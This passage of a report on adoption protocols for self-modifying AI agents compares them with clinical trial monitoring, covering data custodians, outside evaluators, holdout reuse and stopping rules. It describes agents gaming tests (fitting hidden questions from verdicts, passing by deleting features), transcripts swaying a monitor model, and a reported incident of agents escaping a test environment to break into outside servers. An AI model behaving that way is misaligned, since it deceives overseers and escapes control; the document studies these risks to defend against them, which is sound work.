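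The two cases need different safeguards. Tighter limits on who at the company saw the LIGHT data, and on what they could do with it, might have prevented the disclosure. A more independent committee would not have, because the company had obtained the data legitimately. In the vaccine trial, the board could correct the record because it also reported to public agencies. If it had reported only to AstraZeneca, its members would have had to choose between staying silent and breaking confidentiality.

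### How independent the committees are

Monitoring committees are open to criticism because the sponsor usually chooses the members, pays them and drafts the charter. A company that runs many trials can invite agreeable members back. The usual reply is that members' fees do not depend on the result and that most members have careers elsewhere, which a scandal would damage. Those facts protect against crude pressure, but less against a company choosing people who tend to agree with it. A stronger safeguard is for someone other than the company to appoint the committee, as NIAID did for the vaccine trial.

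Committees are also hard to hold to account. They meet in private, outsiders may not know who the members are, and a sponsor can reject a recommendation without the public finding out. But the secrecy is temporary, because when the trial ends, the results come out and regulators can ask for the records of closed sessions. If a sponsor had access to any unblinded data, FDA's draft calls for a detailed record of who saw what. It also calls for those interpreting the trial to check whether patients or results changed noticeably after an interim analysis, since even the most rigorous procedures may fail. This answers much of the worry about accountability as long as a regulator reads the records at the end, but an agent developer has no one to read its records unless it arranges for someone to do so.

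### Who sees what when an agent changes itself

The same separation of roles can work for an agent. In the table below, the custodian does the work of a trial's statistical group and also looks after the confirmation data.

| Role | May see before the decision | May not see | Powers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposer | Development data and all results on them | Confirmation tasks, transcripts, scores and running totals | Submits frozen candidates |
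| Development team | The same, plus how many confirmation runs have finished and which machines have failed | Anything showing which version is ahead | Repairs machines; may report a fault but not order a rerun |
| Custodian of the confirmation data | Tasks, reference answers and outputs, labelled by version | Nothing is hidden | Draws tasks, runs the test and prepares the report; has no say in the verdict |
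| Monitor | The custodian's report, transcripts and any breach of a hard constraint | Unused confirmation tasks | Checks that the team followed the protocol; returns pass, fail or inconclusive |
| Release authority | The verdict and, after a pass, a summary of gains and losses | Results from a test still in progress | Adopts the candidate or keeps the incumbent |

The monitor has more power than a medical trial's monitoring committee. A trial sponsor can overrule its committee, but under the acceptance rules described earlier, the release authority cannot adopt a candidate that failed. The stricter rule does little harm, because the incumbent stays available and a better candidate may arrive soon. If the incumbent turns out to be dangerous, the release authority can take it offline without approving an untested replacement.

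The proposer's row needs technical enforcement because a language model will use whatever it finds in the files it reads. The threat of losing a licence, which deters a doctor from breaking a confidentiality agreement, doesn't apply to a model. The confirmation data therefore need separate storage, with credentials that neither the agent nor the development team holds. Results can also reach the proposer indirectly, for example through a shared log, the agent's long-term memory or an error message that a developer pastes into a prompt. Even a bare verdict gives the proposer some information, and the next section covers how much.

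A program can do most of the custodian's work. It can check the candidate's digital fingerprint, draw the tasks at random, run both versions, calculate the confidence bounds and record every access to the data. It can also apply the numerical part of the acceptance rule more consistently than a tired reviewer would. Anyone who can edit that program or read its storage has the same access as the custodian.

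Other duties need judgement. Someone has to decide whether the machine caused a crash, without knowing which version crashed. Someone should read a sample of transcripts, because a candidate may pass a task in a way that no user would accept, such as deleting the feature that contained the bug. People also have to decide whether an unforeseen harm justifies rejecting a candidate and whether the test tasks still resemble the agent's real work.

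A language model can help the monitor read transcripts, but if it is the same model as the proposer, it may share the proposer's mistakes and approve what it would have written itself. The candidate also writes the transcripts, so they may contain text that sways the model reading them, whether or not anyone intended it.

A small company may not have five separate people or teams. If the development team is also the release authority, the damage is limited, because the team still cannot adopt a candidate that failed. Making the development team the custodian does much more damage, because the people who want the candidate to pass would then control the data, the reruns and the report. If a small developer can hire only one outsider, that person should hold the confirmation data.

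### Outside evaluators of AI developers

AI companies now give some outsiders access, mostly to examine claims about a whole model or safety programme. These outsiders rarely decide on individual changes. METR, a nonprofit that studies advanced AI models, has the longest public record of any of these evaluators. Its reviews of Anthropic in October and November 2026 had different terms, which affect how much a reader can conclude from each.

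The October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), was based only on the company's internal risk report. Anthropic could redact any part of the review or veto its publication. It redacted nothing, and METR kept its conclusions, including that the report was "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". The veto evidently did not soften this review, but when a company holds a veto, readers of a favourable review can't rule out that an unfavourable one went unpublished.

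The November work was much more thorough. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent more than eleven weeks at Anthropic, where they held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data. They concluded that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its earlier rate, although 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them.

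Readers cannot fully check that conclusion. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up. METR had the right to disclose the redactions and whether its findings depended on the missing material. Bot Mutiny reports that the redactions covered important intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. The published benchmark data support part of the conclusion, showing scores rising 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

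METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) still reached a conclusion that was uncomfortable for the company. It agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

Evaluators can depend on AI companies for more than money. METR took no payment from Anthropic for the November assessment, though it used free tokens (the units in which companies sell access to a model). In August 2026, METR announced that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, partly to fund risk assessments. But it still needs companies to give it access. Bot Mutiny reports that METR acknowledged criticising redactions could affect its future access. One member of the METR team had also discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an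 offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. Midway through the assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities. METR had not reached any conclusion on that point, but a trial protocol would make it harder for the sponsor to remove a question.

A monitoring committee hides results to protect the test, and only needs to do so until the trial ends. Anthropic, by contrast, redacted evidence to protect commercial secrets and set no date for its release. Cotra (2026), who worked on METR's investigation of an incident at OpenAI, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible, because otherwise outsiders can't tell a rigorous evaluator from a friendly one. Cotra accepts that commercial secrets and limited staff time make full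 publication impossible. Trials offer a partial solution, since regulators can inspect records that the public cannot.

On 15 October, before METR published either piece of work, Anthropic announced narrower rights for itself. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives a METR team access similar to an employee's and says that evaluators should not hold shares in the company they assess. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave up its veto and can require redactions only in predefined categories. Anthropic still decides whether a passage falls into one of them. Jurkovic and colleagues had taken on the October review before this announcement. For the November assessment, which began in August, Anthropic could redact any non-public information. The company compares the new arrangement with examiners who work inside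 large banks, but those examiners answer to a regulator that can order a bank to change its conduct.

Evaluators also need access to both the model and its harness. EconoTimes reports that at a conference in October, Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, warned that evaluators who test only a model can miss the effect of its harness. If an agent rewrites its harness, they would miss most of what changes.

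A dispute at OpenAI raises the question of what a company's own staff may tell an outside monitor. In July 2026, OpenAI revealed that a group of its agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face's servers, and brought in METR to investigate. In early October, it dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) gives both sides' accounts. OpenAI said an investigation found that the researchers had broken "clear policies on handling sensitive information", and the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

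Korbak said he was told he was dismissed because of how he had communicated with METR. He said that talking to METR was his job. According to the researchers' letter, Balesni had removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them. Balesni believes the company dismissed all three for putting safety before its near-term interests. The researchers also wrote that they feared messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement over safety.

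OpenAI has not said publicly what information was involved, so outsiders cannot judge which account is right. Either way, the case shows a weakness in relying on employees to decide what a monitor should receive. In a trial, the statistical group sends the committee a report that the charter describes in advance. An agent developer can do the same by having the custodian send test records straight to the monitor and by stating in writing what else staff may discuss.

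More outside auditors should be in place soon. On 29 September 2026, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes as a set of voluntary commitments. Under dates agreed in December, each company must set up an internal safety team and hire an external auditor by the end of the year, according to *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026). There is no penalty for missing the deadline. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that dates for control standards and board reviews follow in January.

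| Arrangement | Who pays | Who sees everything | Who can publish | Who can stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trial monitoring committee | Sponsor or public funder | Committee and its statistical group, for comparative results | Sponsor and investigators, normally after the trial | Sponsor; the regulator can refuse approval |
| METR's October review | METR's funders | Anthropic; METR saw one internal report | METR, subject to Anthropic's veto and redactions | Anthropic |
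| METR's November assessment | METR's funders; Anthropic gave free tokens | Anthropic; METR saw extensive internal data | METR, except for redacted non-public information | Anthropic |
| METR's employee-like access | METR's funders | Anthropic; METR has access similar to its risk teams' | METR, except for redactions in set categories | Anthropic |
| OpenAI's own safety researchers | OpenAI | OpenAI's management | OpenAI; staff within its information policies | OpenAI |
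| Auditors under the accord | The company that hires them | Depends on the contract and the January standards | Depends on the contract and the January standards | The company |

None of the AI arrangements in the table lets an outsider stop a release. Timing also limits some of them. The November review covered models from July, so it could inform later decisions but not the original decision to release them. METR has also evaluated some models before release, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and this is closer to what a monitoring committee does. A later section covers powers to stop an agent after release.

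The auditors hired under the accord will depend on their clients much as a trial committee depends on its sponsor, but no regulator will have to approve the product. A developer can reduce that dependence with a contract that fixes the fee and term in advance, lists the records the auditor will receive and lets the auditor publish a verdict without the company's consent. Governments could go further by paying or appointing the evaluators. Anthropic has set a target of 15 December 2026 for a proposal on how governments might support evaluators' funding, access and independence, EconoTimes reports.

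## Keeping test questions valid when they are used repeatedly

A proposer can fit itself to confirmation questions it never sees, because every verdict reveals some information about them. If a candidate that adds input checks passes and one that rewrites loops fails, the next candidates will probably contain more input checks. These may help with bug reports in general, or only with the 600 in the test. If the developer reuses the same 600, the results can't show which is true, and the scores can gradually rise above the agent's true performance.

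### Learning a test from its scores

Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, showed that this works even for a proposer that knows nothing about the subject. They studied competitions like those run by the company Kaggle, where entrants submit answers to a test and a public leaderboard shows their score on part of it. For yes-or-no questions, their attack has three steps:

1. Submit many lists of random answers.
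2. Keep the lists that score at least 50% and discard the rest.
3. Answer each question by a majority vote of the lists that remain.

The simulated test had 12,000 questions, of which the leaderboard used 4,000. Random answer lists that score above 50% on those 4,000 questions average about 50.6%, so each is slightly more likely to be right than wrong on any leaderboard question. Combining the lists by vote adds up these small advantages. By the usual approximation, the combined list scores about 58% on the leaderboard after 500 submissions, and its score rises with more submissions. It still scores about 50% on the other 8,000 questions, because they didn't affect the leaderboard scores.

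The attack uses only one fact about each list, namely whether it reached 50%. Hiding the exact score therefore does not prevent it.

Ordinary analysis can have the same effect without any intent to cheat. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) generated data in which 10,000 attributes were unrelated to the label being predicted. Their simulated analyst looked for attributes that correlated with the label in the training data, kept those that showed the same correlation in 10,000 separate test records, and combined 500 of them into a classifier. The classifier was right 63% of the time on those same test records, but its true accuracy was 50%.

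Feng, Pennello and colleagues (2022), in *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse*, simulated a developer who was told only whether each change passed or failed. The starting model was already the best possible, so all 50 proposed changes made it worse. The developer tested each one on the same 100 cases with a 10% false positive rate and, after a pass, pushed the model further in the same direction. At least one harmful change passed in 75% of runs. According to the tests, the model had improved by at least 0.02 on AUC, a measure of how well it ranks positive cases above negative ones, but it had actually become 0.025 worse on average. Fifty tests with a 10% false positive rate would let some harmful changes pass even on fresh cases, so reuse does not explain the whole 75%.

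### Fresh questions and fresh draws

The safest remedy, though it takes the most resources, is to freeze each candidate and then draw new questions to test it. Earlier results can then influence the candidate without invalidating the next test, because they contain no information about the particular questions in it. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* points out that if the developer revises a candidate after seeing its result, the revised version needs another new sample.

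The sample protocol for the coding agent uses 1,800 tasks per candidate, so testing 50 candidates without reusing tasks would take 90,000. A large code-hosting company might have that many, but ZayxShawn notes that self-modifying agents rarely have a steady supply of fresh questions with known answers.

In *Statistical Gödel Machines*, Wu, Yin and colleagues (2026) compare a candidate with the incumbent on new random draws from a fixed pool of questions. They first freeze both versions, the sample size and the permitted error, then draw questions with replacement and count every draw. If scoring involves no chance, each question in the pool then has a definite result for the two frozen versions, even if nobody has computed it yet. A new random sample estimates the average of those results without bias, whatever the proposer learned earlier.

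The guarantee covers only average performance on the pool. A candidate that had the pool's answer key would pass, and the verdict would be correct because the candidate would in fact perform better on the pool.

Wu and colleagues tried the method on an image classifier, with a pool of 49,968 images and 25,000 draws per test. The first candidate gained 11.9 points and passed. The second scored 0.4 points higher on development data but 0.02 points lower on the pool, and failed. The accepted model scored 12.0 points higher than the original on 12,804 separate images used only at the end, so its gain extended beyond the pool. However, the proposer had little chance to learn the pool in two tests, and a longer run could turn out differently.

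The method is no longer valid if someone counts an old sample again instead of drawing a new one, chooses the candidate after seeing the sample, or drops questions because of how a version performed on them.

### Answering only pass or fail

If the proposer learns only whether each candidate passed, a counting argument bounds how far it can fit itself to the questions. One example uses 10,000 questions drawn at random from the agent's real work, 50 tests that each use all of them, and a 5% error probability.

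1. For a single version fixed before anyone draws the questions, Hoeffding's inequality applies. The probability that measured accuracy on n questions exceeds true accuracy by ε or more is at most e^(−2nε²).
2. The final version depends on the questions only through the 50 answers. Each answer has two possible values, so there are at most 2⁵⁰ sequences, and each leads to one final version. In principle, someone could list all these versions before drawing the questions. (If the proposer makes random choices, the argument holds for every way they could turn out.)
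3. The probability that any version on the list has a score at least ε too high is at most 2⁵⁰ × e^(−2nε²). Setting this to 0.05 gives ε = √((50 ln 2 + ln 20) / 20,000) = 0.043.

The final version's measured accuracy can therefore overstate its true accuracy by about 4.3 points, with a 5% chance of a larger error.

The margin shrinks if passes are rare. Suppose the plan allows at most three passes, after which the developer retires the questions. There is one possible sequence of results with no passes, 50 with one, 1,225 with two and 19,600 with three, or 20,876 in total. Replacing 2⁵⁰ with this number gives ε = √((ln 20,876 + ln 20) / 20,000) = 0.025, or about 2.5 points. Dwork and colleagues use the same kind of count for the SparseValidate procedure, which limits both the total number of answers and the number of times one of the two answers may occur. The developer has to set the limit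 on passes before the first test.

Both results assume that nothing else about the questions reaches the proposer.

Splitting the 10,000 questions into 50 fresh sets of 200 would give a much wider margin, about 13 points, if all 50 scores are to be reliable at the same 5% risk. But fresh sets stay valid even if every question from earlier tests becomes public, while one serious leak can ruin a reused set.

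An acceptance rule compares two versions, so it needs to set a minimum lead for the candidate. Suppose a candidate that is no better than the incumbent changes 2,000 of the 10,000 outcomes. Each change is at best as likely to be a gain as a loss. By the same argument, the candidate's lead will stay below 3.9 points with 95% probability, or below 2.3 points with at most three passes. The rule has to require a larger lead than that.

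A small test set cannot support this kind of reuse. With ZayxShawn's 40 questions, a score could be overstated by as much as 35 points after only ten pass-or-fail results. The paper's test limits the error for each candidate separately, and the paper treats the effect of reusing the questions as an experimental question.

Feng and colleagues divide the permitted error rate among all the tests that could arise. The possible histories of 15 successive tests form a tree of 2¹⁵ − 1 = 32,767 tests, and the simplest correction gives each an equal share. Their better methods pass a test's share on to later tests when a candidate is approved, and account for the fact that successive versions tend to make the same mistakes. In one variant, the developer writes down an exact plan for future updates, and the test is less strict for candidates that stay close to it. In a simulation with 800 cases and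 mostly good updates, the simplest correction approved about 2 of 15 candidates and this variant approved about 5.5.

### The Ladder and the reusable holdout

Some proposers need a score to guide their search. The Ladder, which Blum and Hardt designed for leaderboards, releases a new score only when it clearly beats the best one so far:

1. Measure the new submission on the hidden questions.
2. If its score exceeds the best announced score by more than a fixed step, announce the new score, rounded to a multiple of the step.
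3. Otherwise, announce the old best score again.

With a step of 5 points, for example, the Ladder can make only about 20 announcements between 0 and 100%, however many submissions arrive. Every other answer repeats something the proposer already knew, so the number of possible histories stays small. The Ladder's worst-case error grows only with the cube root of log k, where k is the number of submissions, compared with the square root of k on an ordinary leaderboard.

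The guarantee applies only to the best announced score, not to each submission. It is also loose, since for 10,000 questions and 50 submissions the smallest error bound the theorem gives is about 15 points.

Blum and Hardt also offer a practical version of the Ladder that replaces the fixed step with a required improvement of one standard error over the previous best. It showed only a small bias under their random-answer attack. On 1,785 real submissions to a Kaggle competition, it produced almost the same ranking as the ordinary leaderboard, although that competition had shown little overfitting to begin with. Even on fresh data, a candidate that is no better than the previous best would pass about one time in six, so the Ladder is better suited to reporting progress than to deciding whether to adopt a change.

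An entrant with several accounts can get around the Ladder if each account has its own record of the best score. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the number of questions needed for a given accuracy then grows in proportion to the number of accounts. A developer who runs several proposers in parallel, or restarts one from scratch, has the same problem unless all the proposers, including restarted ones, share one record.

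The reusable holdout of Dwork and colleagues can answer far more queries. Its main algorithm, Thresholdout, compares each candidate's score on the development data with its score on the hidden data:

1. If the two scores differ by less than a threshold, such as 4 points plus a little random noise, return the development score. The proposer learns only that the two roughly agree.
2. If they differ by more, return the hidden score with random noise added, and deduct one from a budget.
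3. When the budget runs out, stop answering.

The noise comes from differential privacy, a set of methods for releasing statistics that barely depend on any one record. Here it keeps the answers from depending much on any one hidden question. The number of queries can grow exponentially with the number of hidden questions, provided that large disagreements stay rare. *The Generic Holdout* (2018), which proposes an alternative, puts the limit on such disagreements at roughly the square of the number of hidden questions.

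In the experiment with 10,000 meaningless attributes, Thresholdout prevented the false 63% result. But with 50 queries, a budget of three disagreements and a 5% error probability, the constants in its theorem require about 15 million hidden questions to guarantee that every answer is within 5 points of the truth. Dwork and colleagues say these constants are not meant for direct use, and they used looser settings in their experiment. A developer with 10,000 questions who only needs to accept or reject candidates gets a much stronger guarantee by reporting only pass or fail and capping the number of passes.

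### Leaks that break the count

The next table extends the example of 10,000 questions, 50 tests and a 5% error probability to other amounts of feedback.

| What the proposer learns after each test | Possible sequences | Largest overstatement |
|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail, at most three passes | 20,876 | 2.5 points |
| Pass or fail | 2⁵⁰ | 4.3 points |
| Pass, fail or inconclusive | 3⁵⁰ | 5.4 points |
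| Score rounded to a whole percentage | 101⁵⁰ | 10.8 points |
| Exact number of correct answers | 10,001⁵⁰ | 15.2 points |

These are worst cases, and most proposers will exploit much less. Still, a developer who records "inconclusive" separately gains something by telling the proposer only whether the incumbent changed. Other leaks are harder to count:

- **Error messages.** A message of 200 characters has more possible values than 1,000 pass-or-fail answers. It may also name the function that a hidden test calls.
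- **Logs.** Running times, token counts and saved transcripts can show which questions a candidate found hard.
- **Published scores.** A proposer with web access can read the release notes, and a later model may train on them.
- **Related questions.** Two bug reports with the same cause, one in each set, let the proposer practise on the test. Wu and colleagues removed 77 images while screening for duplicates across their data sets, and acknowledge that such screening may miss near-duplicates.
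- **Training data.** If the underlying model trained on the questions or their solutions, the first candidate already depends on them and the count is wrong from the start. Old public bug reports with published fixes carry this risk.

### Finding leaks and retiring questions

An auditor can start with the access log. FDA's *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022), which covers software that marks possible abnormalities on medical images, recommends recording who used the test data, under what conditions and with what summary results. The log should include results that the developer never reported. If the developer declares 50 tests but the log records 80 verdicts sent to the proposer, the margin in the example rises from 4.3 to 5.4 points.

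The auditor can also search the candidate's prompts, memory and code for text from the confirmation questions. To detect copying, the auditor can add a few questions with arbitrary wrong reference answers and exclude them from the score. A candidate that gives one of those answers has probably seen it.

Auditors need new questions to detect leaks that leave no trace in the files. FDA asks companies that reuse data to report results separately for cases they have used before and cases they have not. A higher score on the old cases suggests that the software has become tuned to them, but the new cases may simply be harder. For an agent, the auditor can account for this by also running a version from before the first test on both sets of questions, then comparing how much the candidate improves on that version in each set. Suppose the candidate gains 9 points on 10,000 old questions and 4 points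 on 1,000 new ones. If the two versions get different results on one question in five, chance alone would rarely produce a gap of more than about 3 points, so the 5-point gap is good evidence of overfitting. With so few new questions, a gap of less than about 3 points would be inconclusive.

The protocol should state in advance when a question set must be retired:

- The set has reached its limit on tests or passes.
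- A question, a reference answer or a result for an individual question has reached the proposer or the development team.
- Gains on new questions are clearly smaller than on old ones.
- The model underneath the agent may have trained on the questions.
- The questions no longer resemble the agent's work. FDA gives the example of images from outdated equipment.

The first limit depends on the margin of error the developer can tolerate. With 10,000 questions and a margin of 3 points, the set supports 21 tests if any sequence of pass/fail results is possible, or about 270 if the developer retires the set after the third pass. A cap on passes restricts the developer much less than a cap on tests because most candidates fail anyway.

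Test questions can be retired gradually. The FDA recommends drawing each test at random from a database that grows over time and limiting each case to a small, fixed number of uses. An agent developer can do the same with incoming bug reports and move the retired ones into the development data, where the proposer may use them freely. A new set makes the next test valid, but it does not restore the error budget already used on earlier candidates.

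## Deciding when to look at results and when to stop

The sample protocol for the coding agent calls for one analysis of the results, after the candidate and the incumbent have both attempted all 600 tasks. If the candidate is very good or plainly useless, that may be clear after 200 tasks. Stopping early would save the remaining attempts, but every extra look at the results gives a worthless candidate another chance to pass.

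### How repeated looks add false acceptances

The measured difference between two equally good versions drifts up and down as results arrive. A developer who keeps checking can stop at a moment when the difference happens to be large. Pocock (1978), in *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, calculated how often this produces a false positive when each look uses the usual 5% level:

| Number of looks | Chance of at least one false positive |
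|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 20 | 25% |
| 100 | 37% |

Five unrelated tests, each with a 5% false positive rate, would give a 23% chance of at least one false positive. Repeated looks raise the chance less because they share data, but it still approaches 100% as the number of looks grows. These figures count apparent differences in both directions. A developer adopts a candidate only after an apparent gain, so for an agent, five looks raise the false positive rate from 2.5% to about 7%.

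Pocock also surveyed 40 cancer trials from the 1970s. Investigators in 33 of them had already analysed interim results, but 22 of the 38 who answered a question about stopping rules had none.

Adding tasks after a narrow failure also counts as an extra look. Wu and colleagues warn that enlarging the sample after an unsuccessful test does not make the new result valid. The false positive rate rises most when the interim result determines how many tasks to add. In the worst case, one such extension raises it from 2.5% to about 6.2%. FDA's E20 draft warns that an adaptation can more than double the error in this way if the analysis ignores it.

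### Boundaries for a few planned looks

Section 3.3 of E20 calls for stopping rules fixed in advance whenever a trial can stop early for benefit. The usual method is a *group sequential design*, which schedules a few looks at the results and sets a stricter threshold for each, so that the total false positive rate stays at the planned level. The threshold is a *critical value*, the number of standard errors by which the measured gain must exceed the required minimum.

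Pocock's boundary uses the same critical value at every look. The statisticians Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming proposed one that starts very high and falls almost to the usual 1.96. *Samples in randomized clinical trials with interim analysis* (Saaibi Meléndez, Botero-Rodríguez and Rincón Rodríguez, 2023) gives both sets of values for five equally spaced looks, with a total error of 5% (2.5% in each direction). The table also shows the gain the coding agent's candidate would need at each look if one outcome in five changes. The minimum worthwhile gain is still 2 points.

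| Tasks finished | Pocock value | Gain needed | O'Brien–Fleming value | Gain needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 2.413 | 11.5 points | 4.562 | 18.9 points |
| 240 | 2.413 | 8.8 points | 3.226 | 11.0 points |
| 360 | 2.413 | 7.6 points | 2.634 | 8.1 points |
| 480 | 2.413 | 6.9 points | 2.281 | 6.6 points |
| 600 | 2.413 | 6.4 points | 2.040 | 5.7 points |

A single analysis after 600 tasks would require 5.6 points. The O'Brien–Fleming boundary therefore barely raises the final threshold, while Pocock's raises it noticeably but makes it easier to stop early.

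*Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist group-sequential clinical trial designs* describes the O'Brien–Fleming rule as a fixed limit on the accumulated difference. Here, the candidate has to be about 20 net wins ahead of what a 2-point gain would produce, whenever the look happens. After 120 tasks, only about 24 outcomes have changed, so nearly all of them would have to be wins.

Both designs need a larger maximum sample to keep the same power as a single analysis. For 90% power, the increase is 20.7% with Pocock's boundary and 2.6% with O'Brien–Fleming. In an example from Saaibi Meléndez and colleagues, a trial needs 263 patients per group without interim analyses. With five, it needs 318 per group using Pocock's boundary or 270 using O'Brien–Fleming.

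The choice of boundary can decide a close case. Pocock applied his boundary to a trial of two drug combinations for lymphoma, as if the investigators had planned five looks. At the last look, tumours had shrunk in 23 of 67 patients on one combination and 31 of 59 on the other. The difference was 2.06 standard errors, which would be significant in a single analysis but was well short of his limit of 2.413, so Pocock called it "interesting but inconclusive". The same data would just have passed the O'Brien–Fleming limit for a fifth look, 2.040, so a developer who chose the boundary after seeing such results could get either answer.

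Real looks rarely fall at equal intervals, because machines fail and reviewers are away. Gordon Lan and David DeMets solved this with *alpha spending*, in which the protocol fixes how fast the test may use up its permitted error:

1. Choose a spending function α(t), the error that the test may have used once a fraction t of the data is in. It rises from zero at the start to the full amount, here 2.5%, at the end.
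2. At the first look, set the critical value so that a worthless candidate passes with probability α(t₁).
3. At the next look, set it so that the probability of missing the first boundary and crossing this one is α(t₂) − α(t₁). Continue in the same way until the last look.

A spending function that imitates O'Brien–Fleming is α(t) = 2 − 2Φ(2.24/√t), where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. It allows an error of 0.15% by the halfway point. For a first look planned after 300 tasks, the critical value is 2.96. If the look happens after 240 tasks instead, the permitted error falls to 0.04% and the critical value rises to 3.36.

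*Adaptive designs in critical care trials* notes that spending functions do not require a fixed number or timing of looks, although trials usually specify an expected schedule. The timing still must not depend on the results. If someone adds a look because the candidate seems to be ahead, the error-rate calculation no longer holds.

### Stopping when a candidate is unlikely to pass

Section 4.1 of E20 covers stopping for benefit and stopping for *futility*, which means ending a trial that is unlikely to show a benefit. It notes that trials more often plan early stops for strong ethical reasons, such as when the main outcome is survival. It also warns that a trial stopped early for benefit provides less information about safety and about particular groups of patients.

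The same problem limits the savings from early acceptance when the system is an agent. In the sample protocol, only 1,200 of the 3,600 task attempts belong to the primary test. The rest test protected capabilities and are still needed after a quick success on the primary measure, so accepting the gain at the first look saves at most 960 attempts. A rejection ends the whole evaluation, so if the developer runs the primary test first, rejecting a candidate after 360 tasks takes only 720 attempts. Since most candidates fail, the developer usually has more to gain from a futility rule than from early acceptance.

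Suppose the test uses the O'Brien–Fleming boundary and the candidate leads by 1 point, or about 4 net wins, after 360 tasks. It needs about 34 net wins to pass at the end, so it must get about 30 more in the remaining 240 tasks. Even if its true gain is 8 points, it has only about a 5% chance of doing so. A protocol could stop any test in which that chance is below 10%, which here means a lead of less than about 1.7 points after 360 tasks. This rule would stop about three-quarters of candidates that have no effect and fewer than one in 200 of those with a true gain of 8 points.

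E20 generally recommends *nonbinding* futility rules. The designer calculates the acceptance boundaries as though the futility rule did not exist, so continuing a test that should have stopped cannot raise the false positive rate. A binding rule allows slightly easier acceptance boundaries, but those boundaries are valid only if everyone follows the rule. Even if a program follows a binding rule exactly, someone may later restart a test that the program stopped, so a nonbinding rule is safer.

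Futility stopping also needs a carefully planned boundary. *Approaches to analyzing binary data for large-scale A/B testing* simulated experiments like those websites run to compare two versions of a page. Stopping for futility without properly designed boundaries lowered the false positive rate below its 5% target, but it also lowered power far below its 80% target.

Two reasonable stopping plans can lead to opposite decisions on almost the same result. *Adaptive designs in randomized clinical trials* reanalysed a trial in multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, under different plans. After two-thirds of the planned events, the hazard ratio under the Pocock-type plan was 0.88, above the futility limit of 0.85, so the trial would have stopped. Under the O'Brien–Fleming-type plan, the hazard ratio was 0.87, below the limit of 0.88, so the trial would have continued.

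### Why an early stop exaggerates the gain

Suppose a candidate's true gain is 8 points and the protocol uses Pocock's boundary. To pass after 120 tasks, the candidate needs a measured gain of at least 11.5 points, which takes some luck. About one in five such candidates passes at that point, and their measured gains average about 14 points. Accepting them is right, but their recorded gains are on average about 6 points too high, so adding up several of these gains would badly overstate the agent's progress.

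Controlling false positives does not correct this bias, so E20 treats estimation separately, in section 3.4. It says the main estimate should have little or no bias and the confidence intervals should account for the interim looks, and it refers to adjusted methods for group sequential designs. It warns that picking the best of several treatments at an interim analysis exaggerates that treatment's effect, even if the choice is based on a related measure instead of the main outcome. A developer who tests several candidates on confirmation data and continues with the best one will exaggerate that candidate's performance in the same way.

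After accepting a candidate early, an agent developer can run both versions on the remaining tasks, a simpler remedy than a drug company has. Those 480 results did not affect the decision to stop, so their average estimates the true gain without bias. Running all the tasks means that stopping early no longer saves any test runs, though the agent can use the new version in the meantime. A smaller sample of the remaining tasks would require fewer runs but give a rougher estimate.

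### Testing by betting

A program can check scores after every task at no cost, which a group sequential design does not allow for. An *e-process* does. It is a running score of evidence that keeps its error guarantee however often someone inspects it. ZayxShawn's PACE, an acceptance rule for self-modifying agents, uses one of the simplest kinds, which works like a series of bets on the candidate:

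1. Start with a score of E = 1, which can be thought of as one unit of money.
2. Run both versions on the next question. If both pass or both fail, E stays the same.
3. If the results differ, bet a fraction λ of the money on the candidate. A win multiplies E by 1 + λ, and a loss multiplies it by 1 − λ. As a formula, E ← E × (1 + λ(2w − 1)), where w is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss.
4. Accept the candidate as soon as E reaches 1/α, where α is the permitted false positive rate. If the questions run out first, reject it.

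If the candidate is no better than the incumbent, each bet is at best fair, so the expected amount of money cannot exceed 1. If a player stops on reaching 20 units, and gets that far with probability p, the player's expected money is at least 20p. Since it cannot exceed 1, p is at most 1/20. This is a case of *Ville's inequality*, which states that the probability of E ever reaching 1/α is at most α. The bound covers the whole test, so looking at the results more often cannot raise the probability of error above α.

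PACE uses λ = 0.5 and α = 5%, so the money has to reach 20:

| Wins | Losses | Score | Accepted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0 | 17.1 | No |
| 8 | 0 | 25.6 | Yes |
| 10 | 2 | 14.4 | No |
| 11 | 2 | 21.6 | Yes |

A single paired test at the same 5% level would accept seven wins out of eight. The requirement here is stricter because it allows stopping at any time. To pass on PACE's 40 questions, a candidate must lead by at least eight questions at some point, which is 20 percentage points of the whole set, so detecting smaller improvements requires more questions.

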